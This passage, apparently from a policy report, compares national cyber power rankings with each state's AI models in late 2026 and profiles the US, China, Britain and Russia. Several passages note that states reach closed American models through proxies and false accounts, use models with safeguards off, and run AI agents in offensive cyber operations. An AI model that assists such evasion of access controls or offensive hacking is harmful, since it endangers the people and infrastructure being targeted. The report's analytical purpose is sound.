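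A threshold is the better measure for a target with fixed defences. A water company that hasn't updated its software for three years is at risk from any model above a certain level, even if a better model exists elsewhere. Relative skill matters when the defender uses AI too. If a bank's model finds a flaw before the attacker's does, the bank can fix it first. To judge whether a rival can break into its power stations, a state therefore needs to know the rival's absolute level as well as the lag.

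One weakness of thresholds is that someone has to choose them. *Red Lines* calls its levels approximate. They are also based on puzzles, so a model can reach the level for complex exploits and still fail to navigate a real network.

### A check against known cyber powers

If domestic models were a good proxy for cyber power, a ranking of countries by their models should resemble a ranking by what they have done in cyberspace. The best-known general ranking is Harvard's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), which compares 30 countries. For each of eight objectives, such as foreign intelligence, national defence and destroying an enemy's infrastructure, the index multiplies a score for the country's intent by a score for its capability, then averages the results.

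| State | Place in Harvard's index (2022) | Domestic models (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | the strongest in the world |
| China | 2 | the strongest open-weight models |
| Russia | 3 | GigaChat and YandexGPT, with no known cyber advantage |
| Britain | 4 | no British-owned frontier model |
| South Korea | 7 | A.X K1, large but behind the frontier |
| France | 9 | Mistral's models, the best of the smaller developers |
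| Iran | 10 | none known near the frontier |
| Israel | outside the top ten | none known near the frontier |
| North Korea | outside the top ten | none known |

The two rankings agree on first and second place, but this is weak support for the proxy, because the United States and China are both rich, large and technically advanced, which helps a country both to build models and to hack. The rankings differ below second place. France would rank about third by its models but is ninth in the index, while Russia is third in the index even though its own hackers have little reason to use its models.

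Russia's position comes from experienced intelligence services and a willingness to do damage. Its hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, and in 2017 they released NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide and cost companies billions of dollars. Iran has done serious damage with simpler means. The Shamoon malware, which American officials attributed to Iran, wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Both states did this damage without language models, which they can now download.

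North Korea fits neither ranking. CrowdStrike (2026) says in its report on financial services that North Korean groups stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025. One group took $1.46 billion in a single theft by putting malicious code into software the victim got from a trusted supplier. The index ranks the country low partly because it averages scores across eight objectives. A state that scores 90 on theft and 10 on each of the other seven would average 20, half the average of a state that scores 40 on everything.

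Israel probably ranks too low for another reason, which is that it keeps its capabilities secret and Harvard's index depends on public information. It is widely believed to have worked with the United States to build Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. A comparison based on published model scores also misses secret capabilities.

The index is also from 2022, before AI agents could hack, so a mismatch could mean that the ranking is out of date, not that models are a poor proxy. Agents might help a country with good models and few hackers rise quickly, but the public cases so far don't suggest this is happening. Chinese groups, criminals with some training and at least one unidentified person have used AI, mostly models that anyone could get.

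### Four profiles

The following profiles describe the position in late 2026. The open-weight floor is GLM-5.3, going by official tests in September.

| | United States | China | Britain | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best domestic models | GPT-6.2 Astra, Mythos 5.2 | GLM-5.3, perhaps better private models | none at the frontier | GigaChat, YandexGPT |
| Floor | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 |
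| Closed models | several developers, on terms that vary by agency | American models only through proxies and false accounts | American models as a customer and tester | American models only without permission |
| Computing power | the most in the world | perhaps a tenth of America's | modest | limited, partly from smuggled chips |
| Operators | about 6,000 in Cyber Command's teams, plus other agencies | a very large number, including contractors | a few thousand at most | experienced, number unknown |

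**United States.** The entries on models and computing power are the most certain in the table. The main unknown is whether the people who carry out attacks can use the best models without safeguards. American forces have shown they can put a commercial model to use quickly. *Red Lines* cites reports that Claude helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, and nobody has published what any developer allows Cyber Command to do with its models. Cyber Command's teams may have to work with an open-weight model unless they have full access to Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run.

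**China.** China has at least the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, and its military might have access to better private ones. Computing power limits how many models China can train more than it limits how many agents its hackers can run. In 2024 the FBI's director told Congress that Chinese hackers outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, but that figure leaves out the American military and the NSA, so it doesn't compare the two countries' forces. China also has the best-documented record of using models in cyber operations, with Claude in 2025 and DeepSeek in 2026, though it is much less clear how often those operations succeed.

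**Britain.** Its capability depends most on its access to American models and least on its own models. AISI has tested leading American models with their safeguards off, but it is unclear whether British hackers can use them that way. Close intelligence ties with the United States might help. The National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive operations, was due to grow to about 3,000 people by 2030. Computing power is unlikely to limit Britain. The Isambard-AI research supercomputer has 5,448 GPUs, which could run about 15,000 agents even at a quarter of the rate in Yoneda's test. Without access to American models, a British agency would have models roughly as good as Russia's, or worse ones if it refused to run a Chinese model.

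**Russia.** Ranking states by their domestic models would underrate Russia more than any of the other three. Its hackers are experienced and have had access to foreign networks for many years, and *Red Lines* names Russia among the states that stand to gain from Chinese open-weight models. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025*, a security company's survey of state-backed hacking groups, describes Russia's AI hardware as grey-market. That would seriously hinder training a frontier model, but a few hundred smuggled GPUs would be enough to run thousands of AI agents. There is little public evidence of how well Russian services use such agents. Russia's position also depends on decisions in Beijing, because its agencies would have no obvious domestic replacement if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.
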